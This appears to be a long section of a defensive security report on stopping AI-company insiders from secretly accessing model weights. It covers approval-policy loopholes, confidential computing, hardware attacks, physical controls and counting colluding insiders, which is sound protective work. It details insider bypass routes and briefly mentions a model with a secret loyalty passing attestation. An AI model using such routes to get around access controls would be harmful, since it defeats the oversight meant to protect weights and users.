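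Google allows exceptions to Binary Authorization. Services without sensitive data can have looser policies or turn it off, and a few other services can do the same with approval. In an emergency, a developer can skip the check by setting a flag and giving a justification. The flag also lets Google deploy software if Binary Authorization itself fails. The system logs the job, keeps a reference to a snapshot of the code, and notifies the central security team and the team that owns the service's identity.

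Google Cloud mentions no second approval for using the flag, so during an emergency the system may no longer stop a developer from acting alone, though it does make her easier to catch. That may be reasonable for a service that has to be restored quickly, but it is a poor trade for one that can read model weights, because a developer might misuse them through an unreviewed job before the security team reads the notice. For those services, a company should require a second person to approve use of the flag, even though some outages will last longer.

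Google Cloud acknowledges that human review before deployment doesn't suit the iterative development of machine-learning code, and says Google uses other controls to compensate. At an AI company, the same exception could cover much of the work that involves the model weights.

### A harmless-looking edit

Suppose a company's policy for reading model weights looks like this:

```
read_weights:
  approvals_required: 2
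  approvers: [weights-owners, security-on-call]
```

The company is moving its weights to new storage, and each of several hundred transfers needs two approvals. Dan, who maintains the deployment pipeline, proposes adding a program called `migration-bot` to the approvers. The program approves any request with a valid migration ticket. Dan describes the change as a way to reduce the approval load during the move.

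The reviewer sees one new name on the list. The rule still requires two approvals, so a test that checks the number passes. But anyone who can open a migration ticket now gets one approval automatically and needs only one from a person, instead of two. If Dan can also change how the program checks tickets, he doesn't need a real ticket. The change will probably outlast the migration unless somebody remembers to reverse it.

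Real systems allow similar exceptions. SLSA lets a company permanently exempt a "trusted robot" from two-person review, but only if no one person can influence the robot's identity or code. GitHub's *New ruleset bypass type* (2025) introduced an exemption intended partly for migration programs. The exemption "silently skips enforcement", whereas an ordinary bypass leaves prominent signs for auditors.

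A rule can also stop applying without anyone editing it. GitHub applies some rules to branches, which are parallel versions of the code, according to their names, so renaming a branch could take it outside a rule. GitHub's *Repository rulesets user bypass and branch renaming* (2026) explains that repository administrators can no longer rename a branch if that would remove it from a higher-level rule. An administrator at the higher level has to rename the branch.

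To catch Dan's edit, the company needs a test that submits a request with a migration ticket and one person's approval, and passes only if the request is refused. It would also help to show the reviewer which requests the new policy would allow that the old one refused.

### Why no program can check every set of rules

These tests cover only the requests that somebody thought to include. Analysing the rules themselves would be more thorough, but Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved in *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976) that no program can work out, for every possible system, whether some sequence of permitted steps could ever give the wrong person access.

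Their model represents a system as a table. Each row is a subject, such as a running program, and each column is an object, such as a file. Subjects also count as objects, so they have columns too. A cell lists the subject's rights over the object, such as *read* or *own*.

The table can change only through a finite list of commands. Each command checks whether certain cells contain certain rights. If they do, it carries out a fixed series of operations, each of which adds or deletes a right or creates or destroys a subject or object. For example, a command might check that Ann owns a file and then add *read* to Bob's cell for that file. A command leaks a right if it adds the right to a cell that didn't contain it. The starting table is safe for that right if no sequence of commands can leak it.

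The proof uses a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one cell at a time. At each step, its current state and the symbol in front of it determine what it writes, which way it moves and what state it enters next. Determining whether an arbitrary machine will ever reach its final state is a form of the halting problem, which no general method can solve.

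Harrison and colleagues showed how to build an access-control system that imitates any such machine:

- Each cell of the tape that the machine has visited becomes a subject, and each subject owns the next one, which keeps the cells in order.
- A subject's right over itself represents the symbol in that cell. The subject at the machine's current position has another right, which represents the machine's state.
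- Each possible step of the machine becomes a command that replaces the old symbol and moves the state to a neighbouring subject. If the machine moves beyond the last cell so far, the command creates another subject.

At most one command can run at any point, so the table changes in step with the machine. The right that represents the final state appears in the table only if the machine reaches that state. A program that could detect leaks in every system could therefore solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

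The proof relies on commands that can keep creating subjects and linking them to existing ones. A more restricted policy language can rule this out. If commands can't create anything, the table never grows. With 10 subjects, 20 objects and 3 rights, it has 2⁶⁰⁰ possible versions. That number is enormous but finite, so a program could in principle check them all. Harrison and colleagues showed that this restricted problem can still be very hard in practice.

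They also found a method for systems in which each command performs only one operation, though they didn't consider such systems realistic. A command in such a system can create a subject but can't give it any rights in the same step. Later commands recognise subjects only by their rights, so they can't single out the new one to extend the tape. Tripunitara and Li's *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited* later corrected an error in the proof of how hard this case is, but the main theorem stands. Banning deletion alone leaves the problem undecidable, as Purdue University's *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model* notes. More usefully, the textbook chapter *Foundational Results* describes a system that Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented in 1976, for which the time needed to check safety grows only in proportion to the system's size.

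A company can still check its own rules despite the theorem, but it has a reason to write them in a simple language, with a fixed set of roles and no rules that create new roles and grant them rights. The company also has to decide whom to include in the check. An owner can always share a file, so Harrison and colleagues suggested removing trusted subjects from the table before checking. They also left the superuser, the account with unrestricted power, out of their model of Unix. A company trying to limit its administrators has to include such accounts in the check.

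### Settings that nobody can reverse early

A company can make a few settings irreversible. AWS, Amazon's cloud service, offers a lock that blocks deletion or overwriting of stored data until a chosen date. In the stricter version, compliance mode, even the AWS account's top-level root user can't remove or shorten the lock, according to AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock*, though users with the right permission can extend it. The weaker version, governance mode, lets specially authorized users remove the lock.

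With compliance mode, Nickolas Sharp could not have shortened the retention period of log files that his employer had already locked. But closing the AWS account still deletes the data, so administrators whose actions are logged shouldn't be able to close the account that holds the logs. The lock also depends on Amazon's staff. According to an answer on Amazon's support forum, AWS re:Post's *Are objects under compliance mode with retention period deletable*, strict company policies keep engineers away from customers' data.

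The lock doesn't guarantee that the logs are complete, because an administrator may be able to stop new records from reaching the storage. She may also be able to give new files a shorter lock, since a setting on an individual file overrides the default for the storage. An ordinary delete command can make a locked file look deleted, although the protected version is still there. The lock also doesn't stop anyone from reading or copying the data, so it doesn't protect model weights from theft.

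Irreversible settings also make mistakes permanent. If a company locks personal data that it later has to delete, it must either close the account or wait for the lock to expire. Locking the list of people who approve access would be unwise, because the company couldn't replace an approver who resigned. For rules like that, it needs a way to slow changes or make them more visible without preventing them.

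### Making rules harder to loosen than to tighten

AWS lets users lengthen a lock but not shorten it. A company can treat its access rules similarly, for example by requiring one approval to tighten a rule but three approvals and a two-day wait to loosen it.

A program can help identify changes that loosen the rules by running the old and new policies on the same set of requests. If the new policy allows anything that the old one refused, the stricter process applies. The set has to include requests with tickets, or the program would miss that Dan's edit loosens the rules.

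Changes that tighten the access rules can also be dangerous. An administrator could remove approvers from a list until only two of her friends remain. The new policy might not allow any requests that the old one blocked, but fewer people could stop her. Removing an approver or revoking an auditor's access should therefore go through the stricter process as well.

| Safeguard | What it adds | How an insider might get around it | Cost in an outage |
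|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | Time for someone to object | Make the change just before a holiday | A repair that needs a looser rule has to wait |
| Wider notice | More people who might spot a problem | Hide the change among many routine notices | Very little, since the repair can continue |
| Higher threshold for loosening | More people who must agree | Disguise the loosening as a minor edit | Staff may not reach enough approvers |
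| Outside consent | Approval from someone the insider can't dismiss or give orders to | Mislead an outsider who doesn't know the system | The outsider must be awake and understand the request |

Delaying a rule change works only if someone learns of the change in time, so the delay needs to come with notice. Because users could see Grok's instructions, outsiders noticed a change to them in February 2025 and pointed it out, and xAI reversed it. After the May incident, xAI said it would publish the instructions on GitHub so that the public could review every change (Newsday, 2025). A company can't safely publish all its access rules, but it could show changes to far more employees than the few who approve them.

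Requiring more approvals can delay urgent changes at night. If each of five approvers has a 70% chance of answering the phone, independently of the others, the chance of reaching at least two is about 97%, at least three 84%, and at least four 53%. A company might therefore let two people loosen a rule during an emergency, provided that the change expires after a few hours and can't grant access to model weights or logs.

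Requiring an outsider's consent is the best protection against a chief executive, but only if she can't choose the outsider. Under GitHub's delegated bypass, a contributor who wants to add content that a rule forbids must ask a designated group for permission. But organisation owners or repository administrators decide who is in that group, according to GitHub's *Managing rulesets for repositories in your organization*. For its most important rules, a company could ask its board to appoint the person who must consent, and require the board's approval to replace them.

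### What AI companies disclose

In May 2025 Anthropic described its controls on changes to the repositories that contain model weights and security infrastructure. Some changes require extra reviews, and designated teams own the most critical parts of the code. Engineers must sign every change cryptographically, which makes it harder to submit one under a colleague's name but doesn't show that the change is safe. Anthropic also uses the SLSA framework to verify signatures when it builds software, and it requires the partners that host its models to have several people review code.

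Anthropic used its own model, Claude, to help review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files. For example, Claude helped speed up the second review when an engineer made a small update to a change that colleagues had already approved. But Dan's one-word edit to the list of approvers would also look like a small update, so files that control access should always get a full human review, however short the edit.

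These controls cover how people change the rules, as does OpenAI's requirement that more than one person approve configuration changes. Anthropic's account leaves out which changes need additional reviews and how many people can waive those reviews, so outsiders can't tell whether one administrator could switch the process off.

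## Closing the routes beneath the software

Software can enforce an access rule only on the requests that reach it. When Mei opens a file on a storage server, the operating system checks her permissions. A technician who removes the drive and connects it to another machine bypasses this check, and can read everything on the drive if it is unencrypted. Running programs have a similar weakness, because whoever controls a layer beneath a program can usually read or change what the program holds in memory.

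Encrypting a drive keeps a technician from reading it, but doesn't protect a model while it runs. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the AI security company Pattern Labs, explains that running a model requires full access to the weights and the user's text. Methods for computing on encrypted data exist, but they aren't yet practical for large models.

### Who controls each layer

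A program called the hypervisor often divides a physical server into several virtual machines, each running its own operating system. Firmware, which is code stored on the server's chips, starts the machine before any operating system loads. Most servers also contain a management controller, a small separate computer with its own network connection. It works even when the server is switched off but still plugged in, so staff can restart a machine in a distant building. It usually also provides a remote console, which shows the server's screen and accepts keystrokes.

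| Layer | Who normally has access | What they could see or change | Main control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | System administrators | Any program's memory and files, and the local logs | Just-in-time access and checked commands |
| Hypervisor | The cloud provider's engineers, or the company's own infrastructure team | The memory of every virtual machine on the server | Confidential computing, or a hypervisor that operators can't log in to |
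| Firmware | Hardware engineers and the manufacturer | Everything that loads afterwards, even if someone reinstalls the operating system | Signed updates and measured start-up |
| Management controller | Data-centre operations staff | Power, firmware and the disk the server starts from | A separate network, individual accounts and a second approval for firmware changes |
| Remote console | Operations staff and on-call engineers | Start-up settings and anything on the screen | Switched off by default, with timed grants and recordings stored elsewhere |
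| Physical possession | Technicians, repair contractors and couriers | Drives, cables and parts | Encryption with the keys held elsewhere, cages and paired entry |

A company that applies PAM only to operating-system logins has covered only the first row. The tools for the other rows also tend to be kept together. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a NIST draft, builds on an earlier design for scientific supercomputers, in which administrators work from a "management zone". That zone contains the tools for configuring machines, managing identities and auditing. As the Sharp case showed, the company should keep the audit records where the same administrators can't alter them.

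An operator who can't log in to a system can still have some power over it. Amazon designed its Nitro System so that its operators can't log in to customers' virtual machines, and an outside firm reviewed the design. But Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that a cloud provider typically still has administration interfaces that can shut down, duplicate or reconfigure a service.

### Confidential computing, step by step

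Confidential computing uses the processor to protect a program from the layers beneath it by running the program in a protected area called a trusted execution environment. Early versions had little memory and needed purpose-built software, according to MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*. Newer versions can protect an entire virtual machine running ordinary programs.

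Suppose a company wants to run its model on a rented server without letting the provider's staff read the weights. It stores the weights encrypted and keeps the decryption key on a separate key server. The process then has four steps:

1. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory and blocks the hypervisor from reading it. It also disables debugging features that would let someone watch the program run.
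2. As the machine starts, it calculates a hash of each piece of code before running it. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the code changes. A security chip combines these hashes into one running record.
3. The hardware signs an attestation, a statement that contains the record. The attestation also includes a public key that the protected machine has just created.
4. The key server checks the signature and compares the record with a list of approved software. If they match, it encrypts the decryption key so that only the protected machine can open it, and sends it over.

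Step 2 updates the running record from r to H(r, H(c)), where c is the next piece of code and H is the hash function. Each value therefore depends on all the earlier ones. A malicious program that loads late can't restore the record that a clean start-up would have produced, because it would have to find an input that gives a chosen hash, which is infeasible with a good hash function.

After these steps, a hypervisor administrator who copies the machine's memory gets only encrypted data. The most powerful insider is now whoever controls the key server. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that anyone who can edit its policy can in effect decrypt the weights. If the company uses its cloud provider's key service, one compromised administrator account could be enough to decrypt them. Running the key server on the company's own machine denies the provider access, but such a server is difficult to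 build well, and the company's own administrators still run it. The strictest option is to create the key inside a trusted execution environment and never let it leave. RAND's two highest security levels effectively require this.

The list of approved software needs the same protection as a list of approvers, including extra consent for any addition. The company also needs to remove from the list any version it withdraws because of a security flaw. Otherwise, an attacker can run the flawed version and still receive the key.

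### Protecting the accelerators too

Most of a model's calculations happen on accelerators such as graphics processors (GPUs), which have their own memory. Prompts and weights pass through that memory, so protecting the main processor isn't enough, as Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* explains.

Protecting only the GPU usually isn't enough either. *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), from Stanford's Hazy Research group, describes Nvidia's H100 as the first GPU to support confidential computing. A program on the main processor gives the H100 its work and handles the weights and text in readable form, so the main processor also needs a trusted execution environment. The two chips then encrypt the data they exchange. In principle, an accelerator could instead decrypt everything itself, and the main processor would only pass along data it couldn't read.

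If an accelerator lacks these features, the company can reserve it for one protected virtual machine. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say this is not fully secure because the data travels to the accelerator unencrypted.

Large models run on many accelerators at once, and confidential computing for groups of accelerators came later than for single ones. Release notes from August 2025 (NVIDIA, 2025) listed confidential computing for single Hopper and Blackwell GPUs and a separate mode, Protected PCIe, for groups of eight Hopper GPUs. VentureBeat reports that NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72, announced at the CES trade show in 2026, encrypts the connections among 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. A company that says it uses confidential computing could therefore mean that it protects one chip or a whole rack.

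### Apple's servers without an administrator login

Some AI features on Apple's phones and computers run on Apple's servers because the models are too large for the devices. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes how the company tried to stop its administrators from reading users' requests, even while the servers process them. Apple was particularly concerned about emergency access. It argued that a company can design good controls on who gets break-glass access, but has great difficulty limiting what that person does with it.

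Apple therefore built the servers without interactive debugging or a remote shell, the usual tool for typing commands into a distant machine. They also have no general-purpose log, so only types of records that Apple has specified and audited in advance can leave the machine. Staff can't add software while a server is running, because the server accepts only code on a signed list loaded at start-up.

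Users' devices enforce part of the design. A phone encrypts each request directly to particular servers, and only to those whose attestations match an entry in a public log of approved software. Apple can add entries to the log but can't remove one without detection. It also publishes the software for outside researchers to inspect. The server deletes the request after answering, and every restart makes any data left on its disk unreadable.

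Apple still signs the software, so its leaders could order a version that secretly copies requests. Phones would not send requests to that version unless Apple put it in the public log, which would leave lasting evidence. Discovery could be slow, because Apple allows itself up to 90 days to publish the software behind an entry. The log therefore works mainly as a deterrent against Apple's leaders. Protection against an individual administrator is much stronger because the system gives her no way to log in.

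*PCC* (2024), a review by the security firm Trail of Bits, called Apple's design far better than many existing ones. The firm had previously demonstrated an attack that swaps a model's weights as the model loads, and Apple's integrity checks cover model files as well as code. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* offers outside researchers up to $1 million for a remote attack on users' requests and has a category for attacks through internal access.

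An AI company could use a similar design to serve finished models, though faults would be harder to diagnose. It would be much harder to use for research, where people change the code every day. The design protects users' data, which is a different goal from stopping secret use. Administrators who can't read any prompts can't notice a colleague using a guardrail-free model to plan a crime, so monitoring would have to happen inside the protected environment.

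### What AI developers have built

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) suggests one way to do that monitoring. In its design, only a small program called the loader can decrypt the weights and send them to an accelerator. The rest of the system can change often but cannot expose the weights. The loader accepts only programs signed by a build server, which is meant to ensure that several engineers have reviewed them. Anthropic said it might later have the loader require a signature from a safety classifier, a program that checks for harmful requests, before running the model. An insider who wanted to use the model secretly would then have to get past the loader as well as the people who approve access.

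In June 2025 Anthropic said this work was at an early stage and that it was too soon to predict which features would result. In the meantime, it would rely on its cloud providers for physical security and for the hypervisor, because methods for sharing encrypted memory with accelerators were not well established.

Cohere, another AI developer, sells a service called Model Vault Encrypted. Cohere's *Security Model* sets the goal that neither the infrastructure provider nor Cohere can read customers' prompts or the model's answers during processing. An Intel service checks the attestations.

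In June 2026, Apple announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that it would extend its design to rented machines, running some of its models on Google Cloud with Intel processors and Nvidia GPUs. Apple keeps a permanent ledger of the Google hardware involved, and only Apple approves the software. For the most sensitive components, hardware from at least two independent vendors must attest to the software, so stealing one vendor's signing key would not be enough to fake an attestation. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) add in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* that Apple and Google built open-source software for the layer beneath the virtual machines, so that outsiders can inspect that layer too.

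This was a large step, but Apple said it would add the full set of protections gradually during a summer preview. In July, InfoQ (2026) reported that the updated security guide would not come until later in the year.

### Where the chip makers' promises end

In October 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server can defeat leading confidential-computing products from Intel, AMD and Nvidia, according to Georgia Tech's *New Physical Attacks are Quickly Diluting Secure Enclave Defenses*. Intel replied in *TEE.fail* (2025) that such attacks remained outside the scope of its protection. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no fix for the same reason. Nvidia's GPUs are affected partly because their protection relies on the main processor's, according to the researchers in SecurityWeek.

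The vendors never claimed to stop this kind of attacker, so their position is defensible as a product description. But it leaves a gap for anyone who chose confidential computing because they didn't trust the people in the building. Confidential computing is still useful against remote administrators, who probably outnumber the people who can touch a given server. Apple's target diffusion partly addresses the remaining risk by preventing anyone from steering a particular user's requests to a particular server, so an attacker who breaks into one machine can't choose whose data it receives. It doesn't protect model weights, because an attacker can get them from any server that runs the model.

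### Thompson's compiler

Attestation shows that a particular program is running, which is useful only if the program can be trusted. "Reflections on Trusting Trust", a lecture by Unix operating system co-creator Ken Thompson published in 1984, explains why that is hard to establish.

Programmers write source code, and a program called a compiler translates it into a form that a machine can run. Thompson described a compiler altered to recognise Unix's login program and add a secret password to it. Anyone reading the login program's source code would find nothing wrong, though they might find the alteration in the compiler's source. So he described a second alteration that detected when the compiler was translating its own source code and inserted both alterations into the new compiler. After compiling the altered source once, he could delete both alterations from it. From then on, clean source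 code would produce a corrupted compiler, which would produce a corrupted login program. Thompson concluded that you can't trust code "that you did not totally create yourself".

Suppose someone has corrupted the compiler that builds Anthropic's loader. The loader's source code still passes every review. The hardware correctly measures the corrupted program, the measurement is on the company's approved list, and the key server releases the key. The weights are exposed even though every step of the attestation worked.

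Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend reproducible builds as a partial defence. Several parties compile the same source code separately and compare the results, which will differ if one party's build machine has added something. But if they all use the same corrupted compiler, they will all get the same corrupted program. Using different compilers makes the comparison harder, because even honest compilers produce different results from the same code. The company must also protect how it obtains its build tools. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 security talk showing that the tools for one protected environment arrived over an unencrypted connection, where an attacker on the network could have replaced them.

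Thompson's argument also applies to hardware, because an attestation is only as trustworthy as the chip that signs it. If the attestation's measurements include the model, they show only that its weights are the approved ones, so a model with a secret loyalty would pass if someone had approved it.

### Owning the building or renting it

If a company owns its data centres, its staff control every layer in the table, and its chief executive can give all of those staff orders. The company can choose and supervise the technicians, which protects it from outsiders but not from its leaders.

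Renting servers from a cloud provider divides this power between the two companies. The provider's staff control the layers from the hypervisor down. The company's chief executive can't order them to open a rack, but the provider's executives can, and the company has little say in whom the provider hires. The dispute over whether Anthropic's cloud hosts count as insiders was partly about this. With confidential computing, the provider's remote administrators would also need the company's key server to release a key before they could read protected data. Given the 2025 research, the provider's technicians might not need the key, because they can physically reach the hardware.

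Apple now uses both arrangements. For its own data centres, it designs the processors, writes the software and controls access to the buildings. The outside observer who monitors its checks on new servers matters more there, because no other company would notice if Apple cheated. On Google Cloud, Apple approves the software and Google holds the machines, so some attacks would require people at both companies to collude. But Apple also depends on more suppliers there, any of which could make a serious mistake.

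### Cages, paired entry, seals and disposal

Official guidance for AI data centres is still incomplete. Guo and Tomlinson leave the building, its perimeter and its personnel to a separate project, and a July 2026 workshop agenda from NIST (2026) lists several competing or overlapping standards under discussion. One is the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which is meant to protect against attacks by the most capable states. It borrows requirements for walls, intrusion detection and access control from US government rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence. A company that only wants to limit its own insiders can start with cheaper measures.

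A cage is a locked metal enclosure around a group of racks. It is most useful in a shared building, where other customers' technicians may walk past, but it can also separate the servers that hold weights from the rest of a company's own machines. The people who administer those servers shouldn't be able to open the cage, because an engineer who can both log in to a machine and touch it has two ways around most controls.

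Paired entry applies the two-person rule to the door, which unlocks only for two authorized people, ideally from different teams. Many systems check this only on entry, so one person can leave while the other stays behind. The company therefore also needs to count people leaving and sound an alarm when only one remains. Cleaners and repair contractors need an escort who understands the equipment well enough to notice a part that shouldn't be there.

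Numbered seals on a server's case show whether someone has opened it. A technician who holds spare seals can replace a broken one, so someone else should keep the spares and check the numbers on the servers against the record. Apple also takes high-resolution images of each server's components in the factory, then seals the server with a tamper switch. Its staff check the hardware again when it reaches the data centre.

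Disposal is easy to neglect because the equipment no longer seems valuable. Model weights can take up terabytes, but a person can carry that much storage out in a bag and avoid any limit on network traffic. If the company encrypts every drive and keeps the keys elsewhere, a stolen drive is useless unless the thief later obtains the key. The company should still destroy old drives with a witness present and check their serial numbers against its list of removed drives. If it removed 400 drives last year and has destruction records for 397, it needs to find the other three. It also shouldn't return failed drives to the manufacturer under warranty.

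RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes more extreme designs, in which one-way links join strictly separated systems, but acknowledges that the fixed software and limited connectivity make them unsuitable for general use. Even such a facility protects only the copies of the weights inside it. Thiergart (2025), who co-leads the task force behind the SL5 standard, said in *Security* in May 2025 that AI developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' laptops. Researchers can also reveal techniques for training better models just by talking, and a company cannot lock up everything they know, as Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) emphasise in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*.

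### Questions for an assessor

- Where do unencrypted weights exist, including during training, in backups and on laptops? Protecting the servers that run the finished model does nothing for the other copies.
- Who can use the hypervisor, the management controllers and the remote consoles, and who employs them?
- Does the protection cover the accelerators and the connections between them, on the machines the company actually uses for its most sensitive models?
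- Who can change the list of software that receives the decryption key, and how many people must agree? When did the company last remove an old version?
- Will the key server refuse a machine with debugging switched on? The assessor should ask to watch this test, because a key released in debug mode is probably obtainable outside the protected environment too.
- Can someone outside the build team rebuild the approved software and get an identical result? Where did both teams get their compiler?
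- Which physical attacks do the chip makers exclude, and which lock, witness or alarm covers each of them?
- Can anyone be alone with a server that holds weights, even for ten minutes during a repair?
- If the company rents its machines, what has the provider promised about its own staff and executives, and who outside the provider has checked?
- Can the company account for every drive that left the building in the past year?

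## Counting how many people must collude

An insider who wants the model weights needs only one route, whether through an approval, a policy file or a server's hardware. A company therefore has to consider all the routes together when it counts how many people must collude. The minimum coalition is the smallest group of people who could carry out the forbidden action using their combined powers and any further powers those would let them gain.

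The owner of a hijacked account doesn't count as a member of the coalition. When Priya reset Dan's login and edited the pipeline as him, she used two people's accounts, but only she had to be willing, so the minimum coalition was one. Forethought points out that even dictators have to rely on other people. The minimum coalition measures how much this reliance still acts as a check inside a company.

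### A two-person rule that one person can break

Suppose a company lets someone read a model's weights once two of its eight research leads approve. It also has four identity administrators, three policy administrators and five host administrators, who run the machines where the model operates. Nobody does more than one of these jobs. The routes to the weights are:

```
Any ONE of these is enough:
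  - one research lead approves AND another research lead approves
  - an identity administrator resets two leads' logins and approves as both
  - a policy administrator changes the required approvals from two to zero
  - a host administrator copies the weights from a running machine's memory
```

The approval route requires both research leads, so it takes two people. Any one route on the list is enough, so the number of people who must collude is the smallest number that any route requires. Each shortcut takes one person, so that number is one. Any of the 12 administrators can do alone what the company believes requires two research leads.

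To repair this, the company names 12 eligible signatories, four each from research, security and infrastructure. One from each department must now sign before anyone can read the weights, reset a signatory's login or change the policy. The company also moves the model to machines with confidential computing and requires the same three signatures to change the software that may run there. Every known route now needs three people. A route missing from the company's map of control could still need fewer, so the company can claim only that its minimum coalition is at most three.

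Job changes can also lower the number of people who must collude. Li, Tripunitara and Bizri's *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty* describes a buyer who places an order, loses his permission to order, and then gains permission to authorize payments. He can now authorize payment for his own order, though he never held both permissions at the same time. In the repaired company, someone could sign a request for research, transfer to security and sign it again. The company can prevent this by cancelling a person's pending approvals when she changes jobs.

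### Why exact counting gets hard

For a group of people C, let R(C) be everything the group can eventually do. A program finds R(C) by starting with the powers in the members' own accounts, adding every power they can obtain by using those, and repeating until nothing new appears. It must do this for the group as a whole, because two people may together pass a check that gives them powers neither could get alone. The minimum coalition is the size of the smallest C for which R(C) includes the forbidden action.

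This is quick for one group, but there are a great many groups. Adding up the people on an AND route works only if they are all different. If copying the weights takes a storage administrator and a log administrator, and one person does both jobs, the sum is two but that person can copy the weights alone. The program therefore has to keep track of who is involved as well as how many.

This problem is hard even without takeovers. Suppose a task requires ten permissions and each employee holds a few of them. Finding the fewest employees who together hold all ten is the set-covering problem, and nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly. Li, Tripunitara and Wang use this link in *Resiliency Policies in Access Control* to prove that finding a small enough team is NP-complete. They add that many practical cases may still be solvable.

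Small coalitions are much easier to check for than large ones. Li, Tripunitara and Bizri define a separation-of-duty policy as a requirement that no k − 1 users together have all the permissions for a task. Checking whether a system satisfies such a policy is hard in general, but the time grows exponentially only in k. A company with 4,000 accounts has about 8 million pairs to test, 10.7 billion groups of three, and more than five billion billion groups of six. The most urgent question is whether one or two people are enough, and a company can usually answer that exactly. Software can also reduce the work by treating people with identical powers as interchangeable and testing only how many of each kind take part.

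Their definition assumes that having one permission never gives a person another, but takeovers break that assumption. Someone who checked the official permissions in the example would treat the identity administrators as harmless, and so conclude that no single person can approve a request.

Many companies rely on simpler rules, such as a ban on being both a research lead and an identity administrator. A program can check such a rule quickly, one person at a time. But Li and colleagues prove that it is hard, even in the simplest case, to determine whether a set of these rules guarantees that the intended number of people must collude. Adding a permission to an existing role can also break the guarantee. Work by Tan, Davies and colleagues (2025) suggests that the difficulty also arises in realistic cases. They studied a newer model of access control and found an algorithm that greatly outperforms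 brute-force search, but real examples of mutually exclusive attributes pushed it close to its worst case.

### From a count to a risk

A minimum coalition of three sounds safer than one, but we can't tell how much safer from the number alone. Suppose each person independently has a 1% chance of being willing to help steal the weights. All the probabilities in this example are invented.

| Arrangement | Who has to be willing | Calculation | Risk |
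|---|---|---|---|
| Official rule alone | 2 of 8 research leads | 1 − 0.99⁸ − 8 × 0.01 × 0.99⁷ | 0.27% |
| Shortcuts | 1 of 12 administrators | 1 − 0.99¹² | 11.4% |
| After repair | 1 of 4 in each of three departments | (1 − 0.99⁴)³ | 0.006% |
| Looser repair | Any 3 of the same 12 signatories | 1 − the chance that 0, 1 or 2 are willing | 0.02% |

The shortcuts make the company about 42 times more vulnerable than it would be under its official rule alone. Both repairs require at least three people to collude, but one is more than three times as risky as the other, because 12 people can form 220 groups of three and only 64 of those groups have a member from each department.

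These results depend heavily on the assumed 1% chance. If it were 5%, the risk after repair would be 0.64%, roughly a hundred times higher. The calculation also assumes that willing people find one another. But unlike a lone administrator with a shortcut, someone looking for accomplices has to approach colleagues, most of whom would refuse and might report her.

The assumption of independence errs in the other direction, by understating the risk. Suppose one executive runs all three departments, and there is a 0.5% chance that she orders a signatory in each to comply and they obey. The total risk is then 0.5% plus almost all of the earlier 0.006%, or about 0.51%. Her orders account for nearly 99% of that risk, and when she gives them, only she has to want the theft, even though at least three people must still sign. Adding a fourth department under the same executive would raise the minimum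 coalition to four but barely change the total risk.

Suppose each signatory has an even chance of refusing her. If she asks one person in each department, she gets all three signatures 12.5% of the time. If she can quietly try all four people in each department, she needs only one from each to obey, and she succeeds 82% of the time. Each extra person she can ask gives her another chance, so a refusal should block the request and notify somebody outside her control.

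### Having enough people available

The company also needs to complete legitimate requests. If each signatory is reachable 70% of the time, independently of the others, a department has nobody available only when all four are away. The chance of reaching a full set is (1 − 0.3⁴)³, or about 97.6%. Changing the number of people in each department affects both availability and risk:

| Signatories per department | Full set reachable | Risk from independent willingness |
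|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75.4% | 0.0008% |
| 4 | 97.6% | 0.006% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.02% |

Going from four to six people more than triples the risk and raises availability by about two percentage points. That might be worth it for a service that can't wait, but copying model weights can usually wait until morning. Absences tend to coincide, for example on a public holiday or during a company retreat, so all three availability figures are probably too high.

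Li and colleagues combine the two aims in what they call a resilient separation-of-duty policy, which sets both the minimum number of people for a task and the number of absences the company must tolerate. If a task has three parts that three different people must do, and any three people may be absent, the company needs at least 12 people. This matches the four per department in the example, because with only three in each, a whole department could be absent.

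Their results also show how to do this with only six people. The company splits the task into 15 permissions and gives each one to a different group of four among the six. Any three people then hold all 15 permissions between them, but no two do. This requires fewer staff, but the set of permissions is awkward, and the three could all come from one department.

### Splitting a secret among several people

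*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) begins with a puzzle that poses the same difficulty. Eleven scientists want to lock their documents in a cabinet that opens only if at least six of the scientists are present. They would need 462 ordinary locks, and each scientist would carry 252 keys, whereas Shamir's method needs only one number per person.

The earlier example with three directors used a straight line, because two points determine a line. Requiring three people takes a curve that three points determine. Suppose the secret is 5. The person setting up the scheme picks two random numbers, here 2 and 4, and forms

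q(x) = 5 + 2x + 4x².

The arithmetic wraps around at 17, as hours on a clock wrap around at 12, so 18 becomes 1. The first four holders receive q(1) = 11, q(2) = 8, q(3) = 13 and q(4) = 9.

Holders 1, 2 and 3 recover the secret by calculating 3q(1) − 3q(2) + q(3) = 33 − 24 + 13 = 22, which wraps around to 5. Without holder 3, the other two know only that the secret is 9 plus her number. Her number could be anything from 0 to 16, and each value gives a different secret, so they learn nothing about which of the 17 possible secrets is correct. Real systems work the same way with a far larger number in place of 17.

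Any k of n holders can recover the secret, while k − 1 learn nothing. With three of five, for instance, the company can lose two pieces and still recover the secret, and a thief who steals two pieces learns nothing. The company can also issue new pieces for the same secret by choosing a new curve, so a thief can't combine a piece stolen before the change with one stolen after it.

How the company distributes the pieces determines who can collude. To require one person from each department, it would create three pieces, one per department, and give all four members of a department the same piece. If each of the 12 people held a different piece, any three could recover the secret. Shamir also suggests giving more pieces to more important people. In his example, signing a cheque requires three pieces, and the company's president holds three and can sign alone. A company that advertises a three-person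 threshold should therefore state how many pieces each person holds.

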